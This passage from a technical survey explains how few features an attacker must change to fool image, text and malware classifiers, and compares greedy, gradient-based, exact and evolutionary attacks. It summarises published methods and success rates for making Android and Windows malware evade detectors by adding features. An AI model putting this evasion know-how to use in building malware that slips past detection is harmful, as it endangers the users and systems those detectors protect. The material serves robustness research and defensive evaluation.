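On a linear classifier with yes/no features, this second stage would find nothing to restore, because the greedy count is already the minimum. Dong and colleagues tested it on a network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. They limited each pixel to a change of 10 brightness levels out of 255 and turned off the steering. The second stage reduced the average number of changed pixels from 537 to 427 and the median from 188 to 161. About a fifth of the first stage's changes were therefore unnecessary,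 even though the attack had computed a new gradient in every round.

With no limit on how far a pixel could move, and with the steering on, half of the photographs needed 27 or fewer changed pixels out of roughly 89,000. Dong and colleagues found JSMA too slow to run on photographs of this size, where a search over pairs would cover about 4 billion combinations. They compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, counting any wrong answer as a success. Both attacks fooled the network on every image. JSMA changed 18.5 pixels on average and took 1.19 seconds per image, while GreedyFool, also a greedy attack, changed about a third as many pixels (6.0) on the same network and took 0.11 seconds. The second stage can't explain the whole difference, because the two attacks also choose and adjust pixels differently.

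### Adding features to Android malware

Researchers soon applied JSMA beyond images. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) describes it as the basis for attacks in other fields, including malware detection and recommender systems. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted it to the Drebin detector's data set, which has 545,333 yes/no features for each of about 129,000 Android apps.

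The attacker can only add features to the manifest, and at most 20 of them. The average malware app in the data has 62 features, so the altered app doesn't end up with an unusual number.

The attacked networks have two outputs, the probabilities that an app is harmless or malicious. Since these add up to 1, JSMA's two sign conditions are equivalent, and the attack doesn't need pairs of features. In each round, it computes the gradient of the "harmless" output and adds the manifest feature with the largest positive gradient among those the app lacks. The attack stops when the network classifies the app as harmless, when it has added 20 features, or when no absent feature has a positive gradient.

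Grosse and colleagues tried this on 35 networks, which differed in size and in the share of malware in their training batches. Depending on the network, 35 to 84 per cent of the malware it had previously detected now evaded it. The average number of added features ranged from 10.5 to 17.8 and was generally higher for networks that were harder to evade. Network size had no consistent effect on either figure. Training a network on manifest features alone made it easier to evade. In the worst case, 99 per cent of the malware got through, compared with about 62 per cent for an ordinary network, perhaps because the attacker could now add any feature that the network used.

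*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) reports a later run of the same attack with a limit of 25 additions. On one data set, every attempt succeeded, with an average of 13.6 added features. On a version of the Drebin data, only 33 per cent succeeded, and the average was 1.9. An average so far below the limit suggests either that the average excludes failed attempts or that most failures stopped early because no remaining gradient was positive. In the second case, some attempts may have failed because the gradient was misleading, even though some set of additions would have worked.

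### What a gradient at 0 says about a jump to 1

An attacker who modifies an image can make small changes and recompute the gradient after each one, but a malware author has to add a whole permission at once, which changes a feature from 0 to 1. Grosse and colleagues would have preferred smaller steps, because the gradient can change between those two values.

In the examples below, $x$ is an absent feature and the attacker wants to lower the score.

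| Score | Slope at x = 0 | Change when x jumps to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $-x$ | −1 | −1 |
| $\max(0,\, 0.2 - x)$ | −1 | −0.2 |
| $\max(0,\, 0.2 - x) + \max(0,\, x - 0.3)$ | −1 | +0.5 |
| $-\max(0,\, x - 0.1)$ | 0 | −0.9 |

The first three scores have the same slope at 0, so an attack that ranks features by gradient treats them as equally good. Only the first score falls by as much as the slope predicts. The second soon levels off, and the third ends up higher than it started. In the last row, the gradient is 0, so the attack would skip a very useful change.

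Papernot and colleagues explain their method with a small network that shows the same problem. They trained it to output 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Moving the inputs from (1, 0.37) to (1, 0.43) raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95, because the network switches from one answer to the other in this narrow range. At (1, 0) the gradient is small, and they conclude that successful attacks are harder to find there. That is true for an attacker who makes small changes, but one who can only switch the second input from 0 to 1 skips the range where the output changes steeply and gets the output she wants.

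Values between 0 and 1 don't correspond to any real app, but a network will still calculate an output for them. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that using a fitted model this way is a common option, because many models convert yes/no variables to ordinary numbers anyway. But if the training examples contain only 0s and 1s, they don't determine how the network behaves between those values, and the gradient at 0 depends on that behaviour.

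Features with several unordered values are harder still. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) gives the example of a program that calls the Windows function WriteFile. An attacker might replace the call with ReadFile, which reads a file instead of writing to it, or with RegSetValueEx, which writes to the registry instead. Neither is clearly the smaller change, so there is no obvious direction for a gradient.

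The most reliable way to find the gain from a yes/no feature is to change it and run the network. Doing so for every feature means hundreds of thousands of runs per round on the Drebin data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, use a cheaper estimate called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between 0 and 1. If only one feature moves, the average over the whole range is exactly the effect of the jump:

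$$f(x_i = 1) - f(x_i = 0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_i = \alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

To save time, Wu and colleagues moved many features along the path together, so their figures are approximate. They studied networks that classify the items in a linked collection, such as research papers that cite each other, where each word and each link is a yes/no feature. In one example, they removed each link in turn to find its true effect. Plain gradients assigned some importance to almost every link, although most had little effect, while integrated gradients with 20 points came close to the true values.

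Integrated gradients improved the attack results only slightly, partly because JSMA with plain gradients already worked well. JSMA left 4 to 6 per cent of the attacked items correctly classified on three data sets, and integrated gradients reduced this to between 0 and 1 per cent. Wu and colleagues retrained the network on the altered data before testing it, so these attacks partly count as poisoning. Their attack estimates each jump better than JSMA does, but it ranks the features only once and so ignores how one change affects the next.

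In *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search*, Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020) use the plain gradient to choose which features to change, but test the changes on the network before keeping them. Their attack, GRAMS, won the attack track of a competition on Windows malware in which programs had 22,761 yes/no features and attackers could only add features. It starts by changing the eight features with the largest gradients. If the changes help, GRAMS keeps them and doubles the number of features for the next round. Otherwise it discards them and halves the number, and it stops when even the single most promising change doesn't help. GRAMS is designed to make the network as wrong as possible, with no feature budget, so it doesn't produce a greedy count.

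Verwer and colleagues compared GRAMS with an attack that follows the gradient through values between 0 and 1, then rounds them. They tested both on a detector trained partly on malware altered by a third attack. The detector missed 6.3 per cent of unaltered malware, 19.9 per cent after the rounding attack and 53.8 per cent after the basic version of GRAMS.

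## How far can the greedy count lie above the smallest possible count?

If a greedy attack flips a decision after changing 12 features, the minimum feature count for that input is at most 12 but could be much smaller, such as 2. The greedy count equals the minimum on a linear classifier with yes/no features, but on other classifiers it can exceed the minimum by any amount. Researchers have proved limits on the gap for classifiers whose features don't reinforce each other, but most classifiers in use don't meet this condition. Testers can compute the exact minimum for some classifiers, although this may take hours for a single input.

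### Two changes that only work together

Take a classifier with five yes/no features and the score

$$f = 2.5 - x_3 - x_4 - x_5 - 3\,x_1 x_2.$$

The classifier flags an input if its score is zero or above. The attacker's input has none of the features, and she may add any of them. The product $x_1 x_2$ is 1 only when features 1 and 2 are both present, so adding just one of them does not change the score, but adding both lowers it by 3.

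| Attack | Features added, in order | Score | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3, 4, 5 | 2.5 → 1.5 → 0.5 → −0.5 | 3 |
| Best possible | 1, 2 | 2.5 → 2.5 → −0.5 | 2 |

The greedy attack never adds feature 1 or 2, because each has a gain of 0 at every step and the others have a gain of 1. Recomputing the gains after each change makes no difference. A clean-up stage like GreedyFool's doesn't help either, since restoring any of the three changed features brings the score back to 0.5. A search over pairs, like JSMA's, would find the right answer here, but it would fail in the same way on a product of three features.

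A neural network can compute a product like this with a single ReLU unit. The unit outputs $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise.

To widen the gap, give the classifier $m+1$ features that work alone and make the pair worth as much as all of them together:

$$f = m + 0.5 - \sum_{i=3}^{m+3} x_i - (m+1)\,x_1 x_2.$$

The greedy attack now makes $m+1$ changes, and the minimum is still two. Setting $m = 2$ gives the example above, and setting $m = 99$ gives a greedy count of 100.

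Low greedy counts are less likely to exceed the minimum, provided that the attack tries every single change on the classifier instead of relying on the gradient. If one change is enough, such an attack finds it in the first round, so a greedy count of two means that the minimum is also two. The lowest greedy count that can exceed the minimum is therefore three, when the minimum is two. An attack that ranks features by gradient lacks this guarantee, because a misleading gradient can cause it to miss a single change that would be enough.

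### Diminishing returns

Features 1 and 2 in the example have increasing returns, since each is worth more once the other is present. Greedy attacks do better when returns diminish. Write $G(S)$ for the amount by which the score falls when the attacker changes the set of features $S$. The function $G$ is submodular if, whenever a set $X$ is contained in a larger set $Y$ and feature $i$ is in neither,

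$$G(X \cup \{i\}) - G(X) \;\ge\; G(Y \cup \{i\}) - G(Y).$$

Making other changes first never increases the gain from a given change. With a linear classifier, the gain stays the same, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

If $G$ is submodular and extra changes never make it smaller, then $k$ greedy changes lower the score by at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the most that any $k$ changes could achieve. To see why, suppose the best $k$ changes were added to those the greedy attack has already made. Together they would close the whole remaining gap to the best result. Because returns diminish, their individual gains add up to at least that gap, so one of them must close at least $1/k$ of it. The greedy attack picks a change at least as good, so each round leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of the gap. After $k$ rounds, at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original gap remains,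 which is less than $1/e$, or about 37 per cent.

This guarantee applies to the score after a fixed number of changes. It doesn't put the greedy count within 63 per cent of the smallest count, and lowering the score by 63 per cent of the required amount doesn't flip a decision. The same argument gives only a loose limit on the count. Suppose that the score has to fall by at least 3.5, that it moves only in steps of 0.1, and that the best five changes are enough. After 16 greedy changes, the shortfall is at most 3.5 × 0.8¹⁶, or 0.0985, which is less than one step, so the decision must have flipped. The guarantee therefore allows a greedy count of up to 16 when the minimum is five.

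Greedy attacks can miss the minimum even with diminishing returns. Suppose a detector checks a file for six warning signs and flags it if any are present. Change A hides signs 1, 2 and 3, change B hides signs 4, 5 and 6, and change C hides signs 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy attack starts with C, which hides the most, and then needs both A and B to hide signs 1 and 6. A and B alone would have been enough. With 62 signs and a similar arrangement of changes, a greedy attack makes five changes where two would do.

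### Text classifiers

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, looked for neural networks that have diminishing returns. In their setting, each word of a text is a feature, and the attacker may replace it with a word from a short list of alternatives. They state that two simplified kinds of network have this property.

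A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates an internal state after each one. Lei and colleagues prove that returns diminish if the state is a single number, the weights on the state and on the output are positive, and the function applied at each step is concave and never decreases. A concave function flattens out as its input grows, so a change that raises the output raises it less when other changes have already done so. Most networks in use don't meet these conditions. The ReLU function is not concave, and the recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units rather than one.

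A convolutional network passes filters over short windows of text and keeps each filter's strongest response. The stated conditions for such a network are that the windows don't overlap, no filter has a negative weight in the final score, the attacker uses only replacements that don't lower any filter's response, and the network has no softmax step.

Those conditions seem too weak when a window covers more than one word. Suppose a filter's response is 0 in one two-word window and 1.5 in another, and replacing either word in the first window adds 1 to that window's response. One replacement raises the response to 1, which is still below 1.5, so the network's output doesn't change. Replacing both words raises it to 2, and the output increases. As in the five-feature example, the two changes only have an effect together, even though the network meets every condition. The problem disappears if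 each window covers one word, but the convolutional networks in the experiments used three-word windows.

So the theory covers few real text classifiers, but the attack that Lei and colleagues designed alongside it works on many more. It repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient for each word and pick the five words with the largest gradients.
2. Try every combination of permitted replacements for those five words, including leaving some of them alone.
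3. Keep the combination that gives the wrong class the highest probability.
4. Stop when that probability passes 0.7 or the attack has used up its allowance of changed words.

The attack tests combinations, so it can find words that work only together, as long as the gradient-based shortlist includes them. In the five-feature example, the shortlist would contain every feature, and the attack would find the pair. In the version with a greedy count of 100, features 1 and 2 have a gradient of 0, so they would not be on the shortlist.

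Lei and colleagues compared this search with two simpler ones on a convolutional network, allowing each attack to replace up to 20 per cent of the words. All three used the same lists of replacements. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Texts | Gradient only | Greedy, one word at a time | Gradient-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, real or fake | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
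| Emails, spam or not | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

Every successful attack proves that the minimum lies within the allowance, so this was true for at least 45.3 per cent of the emails. The greedy one-word-at-a-time attack succeeded on only 24.9 per cent, so it failed on at least a fifth of the emails even though the allowance was large enough. The combination search was also faster, taking between 13 and 37 per cent of the greedy attack's time, depending on the texts and the allowance.

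### Classifiers that come close to diminishing returns

A classifier may have a few features that reinforce each other slightly and still be a reasonable target for a greedy attack. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, use a measure of this called the submodularity ratio. It compares what a group of changes achieves one by one with what the group achieves together, and takes the worst case over all starting sets $S$ and all groups $A$ up to a given size:

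$$\gamma = \min_{S,\,A} \frac{\sum_{a \in A} \left[ G(S \cup \{a\}) - G(S) \right]}{G(S \cup A) - G(S)}.$$

With a ratio $\gamma$ below 1, the 63 per cent guarantee weakens to $1 - e^{-\gamma}$. A ratio of 0.5 guarantees 39 per cent of the best possible reduction, and a ratio of 0.1 guarantees about 10 per cent. In the five-feature example, changing feature 1 or feature 2 alone gives no reduction, but changing both gives a reduction of 3, so the ratio is 0 and there is no guarantee.

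Wang and colleagues derive a lower limit on the ratio from how sharply the classifier's output can curve. Their result extends the theory to ordinary recurrent networks. For most of these networks, however, the limit also depends on the gradient and shrinks to 0 when the relevant gradients do, so the guarantee is weakest where a gradient-based attack is most likely to go wrong.

Wang and colleagues' experiments are more informative about actual counts. One data set contains network intrusions of 20 steps, with 1,103 possible actions at each step, and the classifier predicts how dangerous the next action will be. The other contains patients' medical histories, with 4,130 possible diagnosis codes per visit, and the classifier predicts heart disease. They attacked both classifiers with a full greedy search, which tries every available change in each round, and with a shortlisted search, which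 tries only the changes with the largest gradients.

They trained three versions of a recurrent network called an LSTM on each data set. The first was an ordinary LSTM, the second had only positive weights, which makes returns diminish, and the third had any weight below −1 replaced with a random positive number. The table gives the average number of changes in attacks that used a shortlist of ten and aimed for a probability of at least 0.5 for the wrong class.

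| Network | Intrusions, full search | Intrusions, shortlist | Medical records, full search | Medical records, shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| Some weights randomized | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| Positive weights only | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.47 |

The full search succeeded on every input, so an average of 1.00 means that one change was always enough. Nothing smaller is possible, which makes this a rare case where the exact minimum is known for a neural network. On the ordinary LSTM, the shortlisted search changed 52 per cent more features than necessary on the intrusions and 82 per cent more on the medical records. With positive weights the excess fell to 1 and 47 per cent, as the theory would suggest. (The shortlisted search succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of inputs in all six cases, so the comparison is nearly like for like.)

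Wang and colleagues conclude that the network with positive weights is easier to attack, but the full search needed to change only one feature with or without positive weights. Positive weights changed how well the gradient pointed to that feature. They also lowered the intrusion classifier's accuracy from 96.0 to 88.7 per cent. On the medical records, accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points.

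The same experiments included the combination search of Lei and colleagues. On the ordinary intrusion network, its average count rose from 1.51 to 3.86 when the shortlist grew from two features to ten. A longer shortlist gives the search more combinations to choose from, but the search keeps the one that moves the score furthest, even if a smaller one would already have flipped the decision. An attack designed to move the score as far as possible within a feature budget can therefore give a poor estimate of the minimum count.

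Full searches require much more computation when one change isn't enough. The version Wang and colleagues used tests each new change together with every subset of the earlier ones, in case some are no longer needed, so the work per round roughly doubles each time. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-Dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with an attack called FEAT, which shortlists features by gradient and treats each one as a slot machine with an unknown payout. FEAT favours features that have worked well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The table gives each attack's success rate and average running time per input.

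| Data and feature budget | Full greedy search | Shortlisted greedy search | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 6 words | 97%, 0.52 s | 96%, 1.25 s | 97%, 0.14 s |
| Intrusions, 5 steps | 80%, 136 s | 77%, 1.99 s | 92%, 0.28 s |
| Windows malware, 14 features | 88%, 435 s | 80%, 360 s | 91%, 2.89 s |
| Medical records, 6 features | 84%, 482 s | 94%, 27.5 s | 94%, 0.35 s |

Surprisingly, the most thorough search doesn't perform best. On the intrusion data, the time limit is a likely reason. By Bao and colleagues' formula, a full search that makes five changes runs the classifier about 576,000 times. At the average speed they report, that would take about 35 minutes, but they stopped every attack after 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). A failed greedy attack may therefore mean that the search was in the wrong place, or only that it was too slow to finish in time.

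### Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

The obvious way to find the minimum is to try every change on its own, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on until one evades the classifier. With the 545,333 features in the Drebin data, testing just the pairs would take about 149 billion runs of the classifier.

No fast method is likely to find the smallest count for every neural network. The argument links evasion to 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list, where the conditions look like "A or not B or C". No known method solves every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Problems at least as hard as 3-SAT are called NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is NP-complete if a proposed answer is also quick to check, as it is here.

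A small neural network can encode the puzzle. Let a yes/no feature be 1 when its letter is true. The condition "A or not B or C" fails only when A is false, B is true and C is false, so a ReLU unit that computes

$$\max(0,\; x_B - x_A - x_C)$$

outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. Build one unit for each condition, add up the outputs and subtract 0.5. The score is below zero only if every condition holds. An attacker who starts from values that break some condition can flip the decision only by solving the puzzle.

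*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) gives a similar proof for classifiers made of decision trees, with each condition turned into a tree. With 13 conditions, each tree adds 1 to the total if its condition holds and subtracts 13 if it fails, so a single failure makes the total negative. Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best changes within a feature budget is NP-hard even for some convex scores. Their proof is a reduction from the subset-sum problem, in which a subset of given numbers must add up to a target.

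In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study the smallest possible count, which they call "minimum change required". For a single linear unit with yes/no inputs, it can be found easily by sorting the weights. For networks with several layers, they prove that deciding whether $k$ changes are enough is NP-complete.

The construction with ReLU units also rules out a fast method that always comes within, say, ten times the minimum. Such a method would have to find a flip whenever one existed, however many changes it took, and so it would solve the puzzle. These results concern the worst case, but a classifier trained on real data needn't resemble a puzzle, and for some trained classifiers the exact minimum can be computed.

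### Exact minima for tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a pixel is brighter than some threshold, and ends at a leaf with a number on it. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees to get a score. In a random forest the trees are trained separately, and in boosted trees each new tree is trained to correct the errors of those before it. The score can change only when some feature crosses a threshold, so the gradient is no use to an attacker.

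Kantchelian and colleagues find the minimum by writing the attack as an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. The five-feature example can illustrate this because its score is also a tree ensemble. One tree tests whether feature 1 is present and, if so, whether feature 2 is. Its leaves have the values 0 if feature 1 is absent, 0 if feature 1 is present without feature 2, and −3 if both are present. Features 3, 4 and 5 each have their own tree with a single test.

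Let $p_i$ be 1 if the altered input contains feature $i$. Let $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ show which leaf of the first tree the input reaches. The program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize} \quad & p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 + p_5 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3 = 1, \\
& p_1 = \ell_2 + \ell_3, \\
& \ell_3 \le p_2 \le 1 - \ell_2, \\
& 2.5 - p_3 - p_4 - p_5 - 3\ell_3 \le 0.
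\end{aligned}$$

The first line counts the changes, since the original input has no features. The next three ensure that the input reaches exactly one leaf, the one its features lead to. The last requires the decision to flip. The solution is $p_1 = p_2 = 1$ with all other features absent, which gives a count of two.

With numerical features, the program has a variable for each threshold that the trees use. The trees' output depends only on which thresholds each feature's value lies between, so a feature counts as changed only if its value has crossed one. The program can also include the attacker's rules as constraints and give some features more weight than others.

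Solvers for such programs use branch and bound. The solver fixes some variables and lets the rest take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the count for that branch. It discards a branch when this limit is no lower than the best count found so far. Once no branches remain, the best count found is the exact minimum. If the tester stops the solver early, that count is only an upper limit on the minimum, like a greedy count.

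Kantchelian and colleagues tested classifiers on MNIST digits, where the task was to tell a 2 from a 6. They took 100 test images that every classifier got right and looked for the smallest change to each image that would evade each classifier. Evading the boosted trees and the random forest took the fewest changed pixels, although both were among the more accurate classifiers. These two also required the smallest changes when measured in L1, L2 or L-infinity.

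In this comparison, the solver found the exact minimum pixel counts for the tree ensembles, two linear classifiers and a classifier built from 60 linear pieces. For the neural network and a nonlinear support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues used a search that changes one pixel at a time and tries a grid of values for it. Those counts are only upper limits on the minimum, so part of the apparent advantage of these two classifiers over the trees may come from a weaker attack. The comparison between the trees and the linear classifiers doesn't have this problem.

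The exact method is slow, so Kantchelian and colleagues also built a greedy attack for tree ensembles. In each round it changes the feature that moves the score furthest. To find that feature quickly, it tests only the features on the input's path through each tree, since changing a single feature off the path can't affect that tree's output. In trees with at most four questions on a path, it tests at most four features per tree. According to an earlier version of the paper, the greedy attack took less than a second per image, while the exact method took up to several hours on the hardest classifiers.

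Those classifiers were boosted trees that Kantchelian and colleagues had retrained on the attack's results. In the earlier version, they ran 60 rounds of retraining with more than 700,000 altered images, each with at most ten changed pixels. After retraining, the median count was 30 pixels, about twice that of the classifier with 60 linear pieces. Before retraining, "as few as 8" had been enough, which could mean either the median or the count for the easiest image.

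The published version drops these numbers and uses a different procedure. Each time training adds a tree, it adds altered images, now with up to 28 changed pixels, for a total of more than 11 million. The resulting classifier was slightly more accurate than the original boosted trees and needed more changed pixels than any other in the comparison, although smaller changes in L1, L2 and L-infinity now fooled it. The solver was still searching after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues started it from the greedy attack's solution and took the best result after an hour. The pixel counts for the hardened classifier and the support vector machine are thus both upper limits on the smallest possible count, and a better attack could change the hardened classifier's lead.

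### Starting with many changes and removing them

One can also search for a low count on a neural network by starting with a change to the whole image and then reducing the number of changed pixels, as Carlini and Wagner did in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their attack first finds a change with a small L2 length that fools the network, which usually alters most of the pixels a little. It then multiplies each pixel's gradient by its change to estimate how much the pixel contributes, and permanently restores the pixel that contributes least. It repeats these steps with the remaining pixels until it can no longer fool the network. The count is the number of pixels in the last set that succeeded.

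Working backwards solves the five-feature example. With all five features present the score is −3.5. Removing feature 1 or 2 would raise it by 3 and removing any of the others would raise it by 1, so the attack drops features 3, 4 and 5 and is left with the best pair. But it is still a greedy method, and other classifiers defeat it. Take the score

$$f = 2.5 - \max(3a,\; 1.1b + 1.1c + 1.1d).$$

Adding $a$ alone gives −0.5, so the smallest possible count is one, and a forward greedy attack finds it in its first step. With all four features present, the second part of the maximum is larger (3.3 against 3), so $a$ seems to contribute nothing. A backward attack therefore removes $a$ first and then has to keep the other three.

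More recent attacks avoid choosing pixels one at a time. They put the feature count itself into the quantity that a gradient method minimizes. The count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes, so it has no useful gradient, and the attacks replace it with a smooth approximation. ATOS, an attack that Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, builds on a formula that charges

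$$1 - e^{-\delta^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

for a change of size $\delta$ to one feature. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a change of 0.5 costs almost exactly 1, a change of 0.05 costs 0.12, and a change of 0.01 costs 0.005. Making a large change larger costs next to nothing, while small changes can still save something by shrinking to zero. The attack adds up these charges, along with a penalty for the largest single change and a term for how far the network is from the wrong answer, and adjusts all the pixels together.

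On colour images, the result depends on what the attack counts. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so changing all three values in ten pixels counts as either 10 changes or 30. The attack by Heshmati and colleagues can be set to minimize either number, or to group neighbouring pixels. They point out that many earlier attacks count colour values separately, so those attacks' counts aren't comparable with counts of whole pixels.

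Heshmati and colleagues report that ATOS fooled the network on every image in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with fewer changes than earlier attacks. They also prove that the method settles at a stationary point, where no very small adjustment would improve the result, but this point need not be the minimum. In the five-feature example, the gradients for features 1 and 2 are both 0 while both features are absent. A gradient method that starts from the unaltered input therefore never changes either of them, even if it uses a smooth approximation of the count. If it starts with every feature changed, it may find the pair.

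On ordinary image networks, the number of changed pixels can differ widely between attacks. JSMA changed about three times as many pixels as GreedyFool on the same network, and even GreedyFool's count is only an upper limit on the smallest possible count. Every successful attack gives such a limit, so a tester can run several attacks that search in different ways and keep the lowest count for each input.

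## How many features have to change in practice?

Most published counts for classifiers not hardened against evasion range from one changed feature to a few dozen, even when the inputs have thousands of features. Counts for the same detector can differ several-fold because experiments differ in which changes they allow, what the attacker knows and how the results are summarized.

### Android malware

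In *Android HIV*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked Drebin, the linear detector described earlier, with 1,000 malware apps kept out of its training data. Their attacker could only add features. She didn't know the detector's weights, so she trained a substitute neural network and ran a version of JSMA on it.

In the most favourable case, the attacker knew the detector's features and training data, and could test apps on the detector itself. In this case, 99 per cent of the malware evaded detection, with an average of 3.5 added features. When the attacker knew only which features the detector used, and had to train a substitute detector on other apps, 60 per cent evaded detection.

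Two other experiments on the Drebin data gave higher numbers.

| Experiment | Classifier | What the attacker may add | What she knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | linear support vector machine | features from the compiled code | features, training data, detector's answers | 99% evade, 3.5 additions on average |
| Grosse and colleagues | 35 neural networks | up to 20 manifest features | the network's weights | 35–84% evade, averages of 10.5 to 17.8 additions |
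| Bhusal and Rastogi | linear support vector machine | permissions | the detector's weights | accuracy halves at 12 additions |

The permitted changes are a likelier reason for the gap than the attackers' knowledge. The attackers in the last two rows could add only manifest features, while the attacker in the first row could add features from the compiled code. Knowledge can't explain the gap, since the attackers who knew the weights needed more additions.

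Chen and colleagues tested how such limits affected their own attack. They first let the attacker change only 104 features, all permissions that Android defines. They then allowed 1,450, which included permissions that app developers define. Against the substitute, the attack succeeded on 91 per cent of the malware with the short list and 97.7 per cent with the long one. Against Drebin, the figures were 9 and 74 per cent. An attacker with few features to choose from may have to use ones that matter a lot to the substitute but very little to the real detector.

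The results in the table are also different kinds of number. The 3.5 is a mean, while the 12 is a point on a security evaluation curve where about half of the apps that the detector originally classified correctly have evaded it. The rest need more additions or never evade it. A few apps that need very many additions can raise a mean a lot without moving the halfway point.

Accuracy also depends on which apps are counted. Bhusal and Rastogi had 12,000 harmless apps and 550 malicious ones, and their detector started with an accuracy of 95 per cent. With that mix, it could miss all the malware and still classify more than 90 per cent of the apps correctly. The halved accuracy must therefore refer to a different set of apps, most likely the malware alone.

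Different decision thresholds may also account for some of the gap. Each experiment used its own detector and threshold, and a lower threshold takes more changes to evade.

Some published figures for Android malware count added calls rather than changed features. Chen and colleagues also attacked MaMaDroid, a detector in which each feature is the proportion of calls from one part of an app's software that go to some other part. They report an average of 35 added calls when MaMaDroid sorts the software into 11 families, and 814 when it sorts the software into 340 packages. Suppose that nine calls leave one part, three to each of three destinations. Adding one call to the first destination changes all three features, from 0.33 each to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

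### Images

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, set the feature budget as low as it can go. Their attacker may change one pixel to any colour, and sees only the probabilities that the network gives to each class. Without a gradient, she searches by differential evolution, a method that improves a pool of candidate answers by trial and error:

1. Start with 400 random candidates, each consisting of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values.
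2. Make 400 new candidates by combining the numbers of randomly chosen old ones.
3. Compare each new candidate with the old one in the same place in the pool, and keep whichever moves the network further towards a wrong answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times, or until the change works well enough.

The best-known results come from a version of the CIFAR-10 images used in a Kaggle competition. On three networks, changing one pixel was enough for the attack to succeed on 63.5 to 72.9 per cent of the images. But many of these images are blurred, rotated or otherwise degraded, and the test included images that the networks had already misclassified. On the original CIFAR-10 test images, counting only those the networks had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 22.6 to 35.2 per cent. Su and colleagues nevertheless write beside these lower figures that one pixel is enough for "most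 of the natural images". On 150 larger ImageNet photographs, the attack fooled the network AlexNet 16 per cent of the time.

A single-pixel change that works may exist even when the search fails to find one. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with about 16.8 million possible colours each, or roughly 17 billion possible changes, and the search tried between 12,400 and 20,000 of them on average. But useful pixels were often easy to find. On the Kaggle images, changing random pixels to random colours fooled two of the networks on 49.7 and 41.7 per cent of the images, and the third on 15.6 per cent.

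With three pixels, the success rate on the Kaggle images rose to 86.5 per cent, and with five it was 86.3 per cent. If an attack always finds the best change, letting it change more pixels can't make it less successful on the same network. The two figures apparently come from different networks, so they don't show whether the fourth and fifth pixels helped.

An attack that changes only one pixel can still change it a lot. The one-pixel attack moved each colour value of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 158 levels out of 255. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes an attack that changes five pixels, but by an average of only 19 levels per colour. This attack succeeded on 61 to 78 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network.

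Newer attacks need only a few more pixels to fool an ordinary network on nearly every image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that keeps exactly $k$ pixels changed throughout its search. It starts with a random set of pixels and repeatedly swaps some for others chosen using the gradient, keeping a swap only if the network's actual output moves closer to a misclassification. The search can take up to 10,000 steps. The attacker knows the network's weights and can give each pixel any colour. The last column of the table gives the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly.

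| Network | Pixels changed | Share of the image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 0.49% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10 | 0.98% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, nine networks trained to resist small changes to the whole image | 20 | 1.95% | 3.1–11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two networks trained against few-pixel attacks | 20 | 1.95% | 34.8% and 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 20 | 0.04% | 17.2% |
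| ImageNet, ordinary training | 50 | 0.10% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 100 | 0.20% | 0.9% |

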